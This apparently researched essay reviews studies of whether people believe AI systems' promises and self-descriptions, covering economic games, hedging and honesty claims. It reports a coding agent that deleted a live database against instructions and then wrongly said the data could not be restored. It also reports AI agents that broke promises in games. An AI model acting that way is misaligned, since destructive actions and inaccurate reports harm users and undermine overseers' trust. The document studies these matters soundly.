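In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and their colleagues ran a series of experiments on how people respond socially to computers. In one, people who had just worked with a computer rated it more highly when they filled in the evaluation on that computer than on a different one, much as they might soften criticism to someone's face. The participants did not believe that computers have feelings. Nass and Moon concluded that people apply social rules to machines out of habit.

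If this account is right, people will give a system that uses "I", apologises and takes turns in conversation some of the courtesy they give each other, including the courtesy of being believed, and asking them whether the system has a mind will not reveal how they treat it. On a different account, their response depends on believing that the system has a mind. The more intentions and feelings they attribute to it, the more they should read its statements about itself as they would a person's.

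Language models could strengthen either effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the research, points out that people credit AI systems with human-like capacities, act on their suggestions, and judge those suggestions much as they would a person's. The overview also mentions decades of science fiction about near-human machines, and warns that human-like performance need not come from a human-like mind.

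*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a short message can change how much mind people see in a language model. The researchers randomly assigned 470 US adults to watch one of three five-minute videos or no video. The videos shared an introduction, a conclusion and a narrator, but one presented language models as machines, another as tools and the third as companions. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

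| | Companion video | All other groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as reasoning | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised ratings even when Chen and colleagues excluded the five capacities it mentioned from the analysis, so viewers were generalizing beyond what they had heard. But ratings for emotional capacities stayed close to the bottom of the scale, and most participants did not think of a language model as having an inner life, whichever video they saw. Watching any video made people more confident in their ratings (4.95 against 4.47), although the three videos together did not raise the ratings themselves.

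People who had watched the tool video trusted language models' outputs more than those who had watched the companion video (4.77 against 4.31). If seeing more of a mind in a system led people to believe it more, the companion group should have trusted the models most. A plausible reason, which Chen and colleagues did not test, is that a companion can have motives of its own, while people do not expect a tool to mislead them on purpose. The question about outputs may also have measured only performance trust, so the companion video could have raised moral trust without this showing in the results.

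Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and also measured reliance. Participants answered eight difficult two-choice questions, such as whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, after seeing a response from a fictitious assistant called Theta. The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities, but the share of answers that agreed with Theta's hardly differed between groups. It was 76.6% after the companion video, 74.4% after the tool video, 75.1% after the machine video and 75.8% with no video.

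The machine video did have an effect when Theta contradicted itself, such as by saying that diving was possible and then that the authorities had banned it. Across all groups, agreement fell from 85.2% for consistent responses to 62.3% for inconsistent ones. Among people who had watched the machine video, it fell further, to 57.1%. Self-contradiction seems to be the kind of trigger Levine describes, and thinking of the system as a machine may make people more likely to notice it. Whether Theta's answer was correct had no reliable effect on agreement, as one would expect if participants could judge only its consistency. An evaluator who reads a consistent but false brief also has only its consistency to judge by.

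Using Theta also weakened the effect of the companion video. People who watched the video and then worked through the questions with Theta rated the cognitive capacities of language models at 5.41, compared with 5.83 for people who only watched it. A first impression of a human-like mind may therefore fade with use, at least when half of the system's responses are wrong, as Theta's were.

A survey by Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, is also evidence against a simple link between human-like presentation and trust. They invented 16 products, including a legal adviser and a system for diagnosing skin conditions, and described each one twice, once in human terms and once without them. The 954 participants chose between two similar products, one with each kind of description. Overall, they were no more likely to trust the product described in human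 terms.

Results varied around the average. In the first of the survey's two studies, some descriptions used words like "know" and "decide" to present a product as something that thinks. When participants chose a product for their own use, they picked these descriptions in 363 of 642 choices (57%), more than chance would explain. For self-driving vehicles described as agents that monitor and choose, the figure was 52%. Inie and colleagues conclude that the type of product, combined with the kind of human-like wording, matters more than whether a description is human-like. Participants explained their choices by what was at stake, which product seemed the lesser evil, and a preference for human involvement.

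These results count against the belief-based account more than against Nass and Moon's. Inie and colleagues asked people about fictional products, and Chen and colleagues showed participants prewritten answers. Neither study included a conversation, where participants might have responded out of social habit. The studies also didn't measure whether people believed an AI's statements about itself, so a system that says "I care about getting this right" could still benefit from being human-like in ways these experiments did not measure.

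### Filling in the rest from what people are like

People rarely see enough of anyone's behaviour to predict it from observation alone, so they rely on what usually goes together. For example, someone who can solve a differential equation can almost certainly add fractions. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make such inferences about language models. They use the term "human generalisation function" for the way people go from what they have seen a model get right or wrong to a belief about where else it will succeed. They collected 19,000 examples of these inferences across 79 tasks from two standard collections of test questions, and found that people generalised consistently enough for a computer model to predict their inferences.

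Skill at one task may be a poorer guide to a language model's other abilities than to a person's. Vafa and colleagues found that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 can do worse than less capable ones on the questions people choose to use them for. A more capable model gives people more reason for confidence, and some of that confidence extends to questions it gets wrong.

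*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants predicted the decisions GPT-4o would make on behalf of a human user. Their average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's average choice. Participants overestimated how similar the model's decisions were to their own, which the researchers call anthropomorphic projection.

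Neither study concerns honesty. Vafa and colleagues studied competence, and the other study examined a model's choices on a user's behalf, which are only somewhat closer to truthfulness. Applying these findings to self-reports is an inference, but a natural one, because judging whether a statement is sincere involves the same kind of generalisation. We know roughly how a person's polite manner, past honesty and professed values relate to what she does next, but we know little about how these relate in language models. Magnus (2025) makes a similar point about belief in general in *On Trusting Chatbots*. He surveys the strategies people use to judge familiar sources of information and argues that chatbots present a new problem.

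Projection would explain why the hypothetical evaluator wrongly thought that only half of uncooperative systems would claim to be cooperative. That might be a fair estimate for people, since some wrongdoers avoid outright lies and others give themselves away. But it does not apply to a language model that has learned to describe itself as cooperative regardless of what it will do next.

The same habit can make people trust a model too little. If a colleague lies about one file, people reasonably wonder what else she has lied about, because one lie suggests a dishonest character. A model's false report about a long file review may be much weaker evidence that its reports on short tasks are false. An evaluator who then rejected everything the model said about itself would also be treating it too much like a person.

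A widely reported case shows the risk of relying on an AI agent's account of its own conduct. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin wrote on social media that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database, although he had told it to make no changes. By his account, the agent told him the data could not be restored. Lemkin later tried the rollback function himself and recovered data he would have given up if he had taken the agent's word as final.

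News stories also quoted the agent's explanation that it had "panicked". If a person had deleted the database, readers would have had reason to believe both this explanation and the statement about the backup, since she would probably know whether a backup existed and would remember how she had felt. The agent was wrong about the backup, and no log could confirm the panic. But it had deleted the database, as it said, and that true confession may well have made the rest of its account easier to believe.

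### Which labels people accept

If people project human character onto machines, it matters which descriptions of that character they accept. *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, an MIT news article by Zewe, describes an experiment in which researchers at MIT and Arizona State University had 310 participants each talk for about half an hour with a chatbot that offered mental health support. Beforehand, the researchers told one group that the chatbot cared about their wellbeing, another that it had no motives, and a third that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them. Half of each group talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early large language model, and half to a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s. The descriptions did not change how either chatbot worked.

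| What the researchers told participants | Share who believed it |
|---|---|
| The chatbot is caring | 88% |
| The chatbot has no motives | 79% |
| The chatbot is manipulative | 44% |

Participants who heard that the chatbot was caring also rated its mental health advice more highly. The effects were stronger for the GPT-3 chatbot than for ELIZA, so the description mattered more when the system could converse well.

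The article suggests that people may try to see the good in AI as they do in other people. Another explanation, from Ruby Liu, one of the researchers, is that a warning makes people suspicious in general and leads them to form their own opinion. Some of that suspicion could have fallen on the researchers. The participants had also spent half an hour with a chatbot designed to be supportive, so those who rejected the negative label may just have been judging it by its behaviour. The published percentages do not separate these explanations. Truth-default theory alone does not predict the asymmetry, since all three descriptions came from the same experimenters and participants had no more reason to doubt one than another before the conversation.

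The asymmetry is worrying for self-reports because AI systems mostly describe themselves in the direction that people accept, and a chatbot is far more likely to call itself caring than manipulative. But the descriptions in this experiment came from researchers, whom participants had reason to think well informed and who gained nothing obvious from praising the chatbot. People may discount a chatbot's praise of itself because it is self-serving, as they would a stranger's boast. The 88% is therefore not an estimate of how many people would believe a chatbot that called itself caring.

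People who thought the chatbot was caring also wrote to it more warmly, and its replies became more positive, while conversations with people who thought it was malicious became more negative. These differences grew as the conversations went on. If a chatbot's own claim to be caring had the same effect, users who believed it would receive warmer replies and could take them as evidence for the claim, even though their own messages had helped produce them.

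## Do people act on an AI's promise to cooperate?

People risk nothing by calling a chatbot caring, but they lose out if they cooperate with one that breaks its promise, so acting on a promise is a harder test of belief. Economists study this with games played for money, in which a participant reads the AI's message, makes a choice and then learns what the AI chose. These experiments also show whether AI systems keep their promises to people, which games between models cannot show.

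In many experiments, people cooperate less with a partner they know to be a machine than with a person, a difference researchers call the machine penalty. People may do this because they doubt the machine will cooperate, or because they expect it to cooperate and take advantage of that. Only the first explanation would suggest that people distrust what a machine says about itself. Whether an experiment can separate the two depends on the game it uses.

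### Why a promise can work without trust in the AI's character

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, used these payoffs, in points worth 8 pence each:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You get 30, partner gets 30 | You get 0, partner gets 37 |
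| **You defect** | You get 37, partner gets 0 | You get 17, partner gets 17 |

In a single round, defecting pays more whatever the partner does. A player who cares only about her own earnings will therefore defect whether or not she believes the AI will keep its promise to cooperate, so we can't infer from her defection whether she believed it.

Repetition changes this. In the experiment, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Suppose the AI follows a strategy called grim trigger, which means that it cooperates until its partner defects and then defects for the rest of the game. A participant who always cooperates earns 30 points in every round. If she defects at the start, she earns 37 points once and 17 in each later round. Writing T for the 37 points, R for the 30, P for the 17 and δ for the probability that the game continues,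 cooperation pays at least as well when:

R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to:

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = 7 / 20 = 0.35

The actual probability of 0.80 is far above this threshold. On average, steady cooperation earns 150 points a game and defection earns 105. If both players follow grim trigger, neither can gain by switching strategy, so cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual defection is an equilibrium too, although it earns each player only 85 points. The players need some way to settle on the better one, and a message proposing cooperation may be enough. The participant only has to think that the AI will probably cooperate for as long as she does, not that it is honest or kind.

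She can doubt even that. Suppose she thinks that the AI either follows grim trigger or always defects. If she follows grim trigger herself, she earns 150 points against an AI that also follows it and 68 against one that always defects, because she loses the first round and defects from then on. If she always defects, she earns 105 and 85 points respectively. The two plans earn the same on average if she thinks there is a 27% chance that the AI follows grim trigger, and above that she does better by cooperating. People could therefore cooperate at a high rate in this game even if they had a lot of doubt about what the AI says.

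### What one conversation changed

Anwar and Georgalos had 234 participants at two British universities play seven of these repeated games each. Most played against GPT-5.2, knew their partner was an AI chatbot, and for each game faced a new copy with no memory of earlier games. One group could not send messages, a second chatted with the AI once before each game, and a third chatted with it before every round. A fourth group chatted with another participant before every round.

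| Partner and messages | Share of rounds in which participants cooperated |
|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49% |
| AI, one chat before each game | 84% |
| AI, chat before every round | 85% |
| Person, chat before every round | 76% |

A single chat raised cooperation by 35 percentage points. The increase appeared in the first round of each game, before the participant had seen that copy of the AI make a choice. When AI and human partners could both chat before every round, participants cooperated about 8 points more with the AI. That difference was borderline significant (p = 0.051) and shrank to 3 points in the last three games, so the safest conclusion is that participants did not cooperate less with the AI than with a person.

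The experiment cannot show that conversation removed a penalty, because no group played against a person without chatting. The groups also differed in more than whether the partner was a person or an AI. Pairs of people had 40 seconds to chat, while participants who chatted with the AI had 120. The researchers ran the no-chat and human-partner groups at one university and the remaining two groups at another, although they do not expect this to have mattered.

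In chats held once before a game, GPT-5.2 made a commitment 97.5% of the time and threatened to punish defection 95.5% of the time. Its promise was therefore conditional, and the threat gave participants a selfish reason to cooperate. Participants did not simply trust the promise. When they could talk before every round, they asked the AI about its strategy in 30% of chats and brought up its credibility in 12%, compared with 17% and 2% when the partner was a person. Anwar and Georgalos caution that the AI's long strategic messages may have prompted these questions.

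The participants' willingness to cooperate was largely warranted, because the AI usually cooperated. It opened with cooperation in at least about 90% of games in every condition, and when chat was available it defected first in fewer than 5% of games. When cooperation broke down, the participant had usually defected first.

The AI's threats were less reliable than its promises. Players who offered to cooperate if their partner did followed through in 94% of cases after a single chat and 98% when they chatted every round, but players carried out only half of their threats. Anwar and Georgalos describe this as a pattern among participants, but the figures pool both speakers, and the AI made nearly all of the conditional offers. It also made nearly all of the threats in the chats that the threat figure comes from. The figures therefore mostly reflect GPT-5.2's behavior. Some threats may have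 referred to the partner's next defection rather than the last one, which would make the AI look less consistent than it was.

GPT-5.2's good record in this game may not extend to others. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, how often it broke its word to copies of itself depended heavily on the game. A participant who concluded from seven games in the laboratory that GPT-5.2 keeps its promises could therefore be quite wrong about a different game.

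Without chat, about 40% of participants always defected, according to a statistical model that sorts players by the strategy that best fits their choices. The AI opened with cooperation and retaliated when they defected, so these participants earned less than they would have by cooperating. They defected either because they distrusted the AI or because they failed to think past the first round.

The same method suggests that people behave differently towards an AI even when they cooperate with it about as much as with a person. With chat before every round, the most common strategy towards the AI was to cooperate whatever it did, which 40% of participants did with the AI and 15% with a human partner. The most common strategy towards a person was tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move; 40% used it with a human partner and none with the AI. Cooperating unconditionally could be a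 sign of over-trust, because it in effect means no longer checking whether the partner keeps its word.

This result is tentative. The difference between 40% and 15% is not statistically significant (p = 0.062). All the cooperative strategies also look identical until someone defects, and only 16% of rounds in that condition came after a defection, so participants might have retaliated if the AI had defected more often. Among those who chatted with the AI only once per game, grim trigger was the most common strategy at 56%, and only 14% cooperated unconditionally. The researchers didn't ask participants what they expected the AI to do, so their expectations have to be inferred from how they played.

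### Believing a promise and defecting anyway

People are most tempted to take advantage of a reliable partner when the two will never meet again. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, studied this situation with 1,152 students in three Chinese cities. Each student played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner in every round. In each round, the partners sent two messages each, chose whether to cooperate, and then saw the result.

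Some students played against other students, and others played against agents based on GPT-4. The researchers gave each agent one of three personas. The cooperative agent aimed to help its human partner, the selfish agent aimed to maximise its own score, and the fair agent balanced its own interest against the common interest, with a slight preference for its own. The researchers did not instruct any of the agents to make or break agreements.

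The cooperative, fair and selfish agents all often reached agreements to cooperate. The cooperative agents consistently kept these agreements, the fair agents occasionally broke them, and the selfish agents often did. But when students knew that their partners were machines, they cooperated most with the fair agents, about as much as with other students (d = −0.11, p = 0.3). They cooperated with the cooperative agents much less than with other students, by about half a standard deviation (d = −0.52), and least of all with the selfish agents.

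The students did not seem to think that the cooperative agents were lying. In a questionnaire after the ten rounds, they rated both the cooperative and the fair agents as more trustworthy, cooperative and likable than students rated their human partners. The high ratings of the cooperative agents matched what the students had seen, since those agents had kept their promises. But many of the students still promised to cooperate with them and then defected. Someone who saw only these choices might conclude that the students distrusted the cooperative agents, despite the ratings.

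Exploitation explains both results, because the more certain a player in a one-off game is that her partner will cooperate, the more certain she is of getting the highest payoff by defecting. This account fits the guesses students made when Wang and colleagues paid a bonus for correctly guessing how often other participants had cooperated. The guesses of students who faced cooperative agents were polarised. Some apparently expected their peers to reciprocate the agents' cooperation, and others expected them to exploit it.

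This evidence is indirect because the researchers did not ask students, before each choice, how likely the agent was to keep its promise. An earlier experiment by Karpus and colleagues (2021) did examine expectations. According to Anwar and Georgalos, it found that people in one-off games without communication expected an AI to be as cooperative as a person, yet cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. At least in that experiment, the machine penalty came from people being more willing to exploit the machine rather than from doubts about whether it would cooperate.

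People cooperated most with the fair agents, which broke a few promises. Wang and colleagues suggest that this imperfection made the agents resemble people, who cooperate but stop when others do not. However, the three kinds of agent also wrote different messages, and students saw the fair agents as comparable to people in intelligence. Across all three kinds, perceived intelligence predicted cooperation better than perceived fairness did, while trustworthiness mattered less than it did between people. The experiment did not isolate the effect of broken promises, so it gives developers no reason to build an AI that sometimes breaks its word.

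Students also broke their own promises more often with agents in general than with other students. They reached agreements most often with fair agents, so the equal rate of cooperation may partly reflect more agreements that students took somewhat less seriously.

### What people expect before any promise

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, found clearer signs of disbelief. In their online experiment, 2,905 people played five standard two-player games. In each pair, ChatGPT could take over the decision for one player, who still received the money. The other player gave separate answers for when a person decided and when ChatGPT did.

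| Decision | When ChatGPT decides for the partner | When the partner decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the partner with money | 62% | 74% |
| Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 56% |
| Cooperates in the stag hunt | 70% | 76% |
| Average amount returned to a partner who trusted | 2.35 | 2.55 |

The stag hunt is especially useful for telling whether people fail to cooperate because they doubt their partner will or because they want to exploit the partner. Each player can cooperate for a large joint reward or take a smaller one that is safe. A player who is confident that her partner will cooperate earns most by cooperating too, so she gains nothing by exploiting the partner. The fall from 76% to 70% therefore suggests that people doubted ChatGPT would cooperate. The researchers' index of belief in the partner's kindness was also lower for ChatGPT (0.61 against 0.66).

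The last row of the table shows that people returned less money when ChatGPT had made the decision to trust them, even though a real person would bear the loss. Disbelief cannot explain this result, because by the time a player decides how much to return, her partner has already trusted her, so she has nothing left to predict. In the questionnaire, participants said they were less concerned about equality when an AI decided for the other person. Both disbelief and weaker concern for the partner seem to have contributed to the machine penalty in this experiment.

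The doubts about ChatGPT were mostly misplaced. According to *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026), a news report on the study, ChatGPT usually made cooperative and generous choices, and the players lost money mainly because people held back. The exception was a game in which both players earn more if they pick the same item from a list. ChatGPT rarely chose the most popular answer, so people had good reason to find it hard to predict.

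The differences are modest, and the design may have enlarged them, because people who answer the same question once for a person and once for ChatGPT may feel that their answers ought to differ. When participants did not know whether a person or ChatGPT had decided, they chose about as generously as they did towards a person, even though they expected others to delegate decisions to ChatGPT fairly often. If they had firmly believed that ChatGPT was less kind, the possibility of facing it should have made them somewhat more cautious.

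*Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (2026) reports that participants held different social norms for people and for language models in two games about dividing money. Choices in such games may therefore reflect what people think is appropriate towards an AI as well as what they predict it will do.

Some people expect AI systems to cooperate even without a promise, but the evidence is thin. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a guessing game in groups of three. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins £3, which tied players share. If all the players reason it through and expect the others to do the same, they all choose zero.

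The students chose lower numbers against ChatGPT and Claude than against other students (an average of 23, compared with 29), and 11 of them chose zero against the models. When asked why, six of the 11 mentioned the models' ability to reason, and four said they expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize. The evidence for the expectation of cooperation in the paper's title therefore comes largely from four people, under 6% of the sample. All the students had played against people first, so practice may explain part of the change.

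Students who expected the models to choose zero were wrong, since both chose 50. But a student who chose zero still won the whole prize, because two thirds of the average of 50, 50 and zero is about 22, which is closer to zero than to 50. A participant in this game could therefore badly misjudge the AI and have no reason to suspect her mistake from her earnings.

### Promises that ChatGPT writes for a person

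An AI can also write a promise that a person makes. In *Trust in times of AI*, Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues (2023) used a trust game with 1,082 participants to test whether people believe such promises. The first player can end the game, which gives each player £1.25, or trust the second player. If the second player acts selfishly, he gets £3.50 and the first player gets nothing. If he honours her trust, he gets £2.50 and she has a five-in-six chance of £3. She can expect to earn more by trusting him if she thinks he is more than 50% likely to honour her trust.

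The second player could send a message first. In one condition he had to write it himself, and in another he could instead pick one of five promises written by ChatGPT. Both players knew about this option and knew that no more than half of the people in an earlier test had recognised these messages as AI-generated.

| | Own words only | ChatGPT's promises also available |
|---|---|---|
| Second players who made a promise | 56% | 82% |
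| Those who kept it | 79% | 78% |
| First players who trusted after a promise | 62% | 57% |
| First players' average estimate, after a promise, of how many second players would honour trust | 63% | 57% |
| Second players who did honour trust | 66% | 76% |

Promises became much more common, and people kept them just as often. Bogliacino and colleagues had expected less trustworthy players to let ChatGPT make their promises for them, but found no sign of this. They conclude that people believed the AI-generated promises less. The evidence for that is weak, because the difference between 63% and 57% falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058) and nobody was paid for accurate estimates.

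After receiving a promise, first players underestimated how many second players would honour their trust. The gap was 3 percentage points when everyone wrote their own messages and 19 points when ChatGPT's promises were available. Some of the doubt extended to promises that people wrote themselves when ChatGPT was available, which only 58% of first players trusted. One explanation is that people see an easy promise as weak evidence of the sender's trustworthiness. But untrustworthy players were not more likely to use ChatGPT's promises, so the extra doubt was unwarranted.

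Silence also became suspicious when ChatGPT's promises were available. Only nine of the 32 first players (28%) whose partner sent no message trusted that partner, although 66% of the silent partners would have honoured that trust. Both figures are imprecise because there were so few cases. They fit the idea that people read more into a missing promise when promising takes almost no effort, and here people seem to have read too much into it. Each promise in this experiment was a person's, and that person decided whether to keep it, so the results are weak evidence about whether people believe promises that an AI makes on its own account.

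### Why people cooperate in some experiments and not in others

Repetition explains much of the difference between the findings. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, a participant who exploited the AI faced retaliation in the next round. The students who interacted with Wang and colleagues' cooperative agents faced none, and neither did the players in Dvorak and colleagues' games. A person with the same opinion of the AI could reasonably cooperate in the first experiment and defect in the other two. Repetition also lets people correct a mistaken opinion, for instance when they choose repeatedly among partners labelled as bots or humans.

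Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because people also cooperate more with language models in one-round games when they can communicate (Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov, 2025, cited in Anwar and Georgalos). Even pre-programmed messages from a machine roughly doubled the rate of mutual cooperation in work by Crandall and colleagues (2018), which Anwar and Georgalos also cite.

What an AI promises may matter more than how reliably it keeps the promise. GPT-5.2 said it would cooperate if the participant did and retaliate otherwise, and it usually kept the first part of that promise. The cooperative agents in the Chinese experiment cooperated whatever people did, and people took advantage of them. This difference would explain why the most reliable promise did not produce the most cooperation, but nobody has tested it by having the same model make conditional promises to some people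 and unconditional ones to others.

Telling people that their partner is an AI has different effects in different studies. Dvorak and colleagues found a machine penalty only when people knew that ChatGPT had made the decision. But Anwar and Georgalos told participants from the start that they were playing against an AI, and those who could chat with it cooperated at least as much as people did with each other. When Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment without revealing whether partners were human or machine, the main results did not change, so the cooperative agents' poor results do not seem to depend on the label. The label probably matters most when people know little else about their partner.

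The stakes in all these experiments were low. Participants earned about £15 on average in the repeated games and about £2 in the trust game with ChatGPT's promises, far less than a company could lose by approving a faulty security review. It is unclear whether higher stakes would make people more careful about an AI's promises or more tempted to exploit them. Participants in the prisoner's dilemma experiments also saw the AI's choice as soon as each round ended, so believing a false promise lost them at most a few points before they found out. An evaluator who accepts "I will read every file" without checking the log may never learn that it was false, so the cooperation rates from these games are a poor guide to how readily she would believe such a promise.

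## Does an AI gain trust by talking about its own honesty and limits?

People can rarely check what an AI system says about itself as quickly as they can check a promise made in a game. A chatbot may say that it values honesty, that its data may be biased, that it isn't sure of an answer, or that it is sorry for a mistake. The user then has to decide how much to rely on what it says next.

Some of these statements are much more informative to a user than others. A dishonest system could also say "I am honest", and the claim applies equally to every answer. An admission such as "I have little training data on this dish" gives the user a reason to doubt one particular answer. It may also be evidence of the system's candour, since a system trained only to be believed would tend to leave it out.

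An AI's admission of uncertainty is informative only if the AI makes it more often when it is wrong. Suppose an AI answers 70% of questions correctly, and says "I'm not sure" with 60% of its wrong answers but only 20% of its right ones. Its hedged answers then have a 44% chance of being right, and its other answers have an 82% chance. If the AI instead hedged on half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones, both figures would be 70%, and users could not use the hedge to decide which answers to check.

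### Professing honesty, transparency or fairness

Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024), in *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, had 160 people estimate the calories in photographed meals with an AI assistant's help. In each of 15 rounds, participants picked one of four calorie figures, then saw the AI's choice and its explanation. They ticked a box if they thought the AI could estimate the dish better than they could, and decided whether to submit their own answer or the AI's. They gained ten points for a correct answer and lost ten for a wrong one. After seeing the correct figure, they could adjust a meter showing their trust in the AI, from 0 to 100.

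The AI was right in 11 of the 15 rounds, and its mistakes came in the same rounds for everyone. Only the explanations differed between the four groups of 40 people. A plain version gave the source of the data, a calorie total and the AI's choice. The other three versions also began by professing a principle:

- The honesty version began "I think it is important to be honest". It then described what the AI was unsure about and why, and gave a confidence level.
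- The transparency version described how the AI had reached its answer, for instance by matching the photo to a similar dish.
- The fairness version said that it was important to be fair and unbiased, and then described possible sources of bias. For an Indian curry, it explained that the only people who had labelled the ingredients were Western and that none was listed as a chef.

Mehrotra and colleagues scored each round by whether the participant's or the AI's estimate was closer to the truth, which one she thought was better, and which one she submitted. Her trust was appropriate if she submitted the estimate she thought was better and it was at least as close as the other. She over-trusted the AI if she preferred and submitted its estimate when her own was closer, and under-trusted it if she preferred and submitted her own when the AI's was closer. If she submitted the estimate she thought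 was worse, the researchers called her inconsistent and classed the outcome as good or bad depending on how that estimate compared with the other.

| Share of rounds | Plain | Honesty | Transparency | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate trust | 41.8% | 43.3% | 41.0% | 55.2% |
| Over-trust | 5.0% | 5.3% | 6.5% | 8.8% |
| Under-trust | 12.3% | 15.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Inconsistent, good outcome | 32.7% | 28.5% | 30.2% | 21.8% |
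| Inconsistent, bad outcome | 7.8% | 6.8% | 6.8% | 6.0% |

Compared with the plain version, only the fairness version reliably increased appropriate trust, multiplying its odds in any given round by about 1.8. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that explanations about bias made participants think harder about the AI's answer. One participant said that the AI had correctly admitted being unsure about the vegetables in a salad, so they chose a different answer, which was right. An informative admission should work this way. But another participant reasoned that if the AI said its dataset was biased, this was probably true, and that the AI was more trustworthy than their own common sense. That participant seems to have taken the admission as a sign of good character and relied on the AI more.

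The improvement in decisions was small. Participants submitted an answer at least as close as the alternative in about 77% of rounds with the fairness version and 75% with the plain one (the sum of the rows for appropriate trust and inconsistency with a good outcome). Most of the gain in appropriate trust therefore came from participants acting in line with their stated opinion more often, rather than making better choices. Some of the inconsistency was deliberate. One participant admitted to ticking the box and then not following the AI to see what would happen.

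Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that the admissions of bias made trust more appropriate by increasing it. People under-trusted the AI less than with the plain version and over-trusted it more, although neither difference was statistically significant. More trust could be an improvement in this experiment because the AI was right 73% of the time, and with the plain version people under-trusted it more often than they over-trusted it. If the AI had been much less accurate, an explanation that made people follow it more could have done harm.

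The honesty version barely changed appropriate trust, but participants who saw it reported more trust on the meter. When the AI had just made a mistake, they rated it about 8 points higher than participants who saw the plain version did. The AI was equally accurate in both groups, so the extra trust cannot reflect better answers. Some of it could still be warranted as moral trust, because this version did tell people more about what it was unsure of. One participant explained that the AI mostly talked about being honest, and that after all the rounds they thought it was honest and so trusted it.

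This experiment comes close to testing a bare claim of honesty, but the AI never said that honesty was important without adding something informative, and the explanations in which it professed a principle were more than twice as long as the plain ones. We therefore can't tell how much of the extra trust came from the word "honest". The results do suggest that professing a principle is not enough to improve calibration, since only one of the three versions that did so produced more appropriate trust. To separate the effects of the claim and the admission, researchers could give people the same answers with either one alone, both or neither.

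### Saying "I'm not sure"

A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" is the simplest admission of a limit. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such hedges by having 404 people each answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Participants could use any resources, and most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and chose the questions so that exactly half of the answers were right.

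One group saw the AI's answers without hedges. For a second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". A third group saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like", and a fourth group had no AI. Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

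| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer was correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Intention to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

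First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI, confidence in its answers and intention to use it, while raising accuracy. They did not change how trustworthy people thought the AI was. The trustworthiness score combines ability, goodwill and integrity, so a gain in one could have hidden a loss in another. Still, these results show no sign that an AI gains trust overall by admitting doubt. One participant found the AI too non-committal to trust.

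Random hedges made people more accurate, and in an exploratory analysis Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement to less reliance on wrong answers. Agreeing less with every answer would have left accuracy unchanged, because the AI was right half the time and participants would have rejected as many right answers as wrong ones. The hedges probably led people to check other sources, which can show which answers are wrong. Participants in the first-person group said they had searched the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others.

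The benefit extended to answers without a hedge. Participants who saw first-person hedges were right on 75.7% of the questions where the AI hedged and 73.6% of those where it did not, compared with 63.9% for the group that saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges seem to have had a narrower effect. They lowered agreement with the hedged answers from 84.7% to 70.9%, but did not reduce people's intention to use the system. Perhaps people took "I'm not sure" as a description of the system and "It's not clear" as a description of the question. This is only one reading, because the two kinds of hedge differed significantly only in their effect on people's intention to use the system.

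Participants whose AI search engine hedged in the first person did about as well as people who had no AI. The search engine was wrong half the time, so the hedges mostly undid the harm it caused. If a system is usually right, the same hedges might lead people to reject good answers. In another, preliminary experiment, expressions of uncertainty led people to check an AI's citations more. They then adopted fewer of the answers that didn't match their citations, and about as many of the answers that did. This is a good result, but it requires a source that users can check. An evaluator who reads "I'm not sure I covered everything" has a comparable source if she can open the log.

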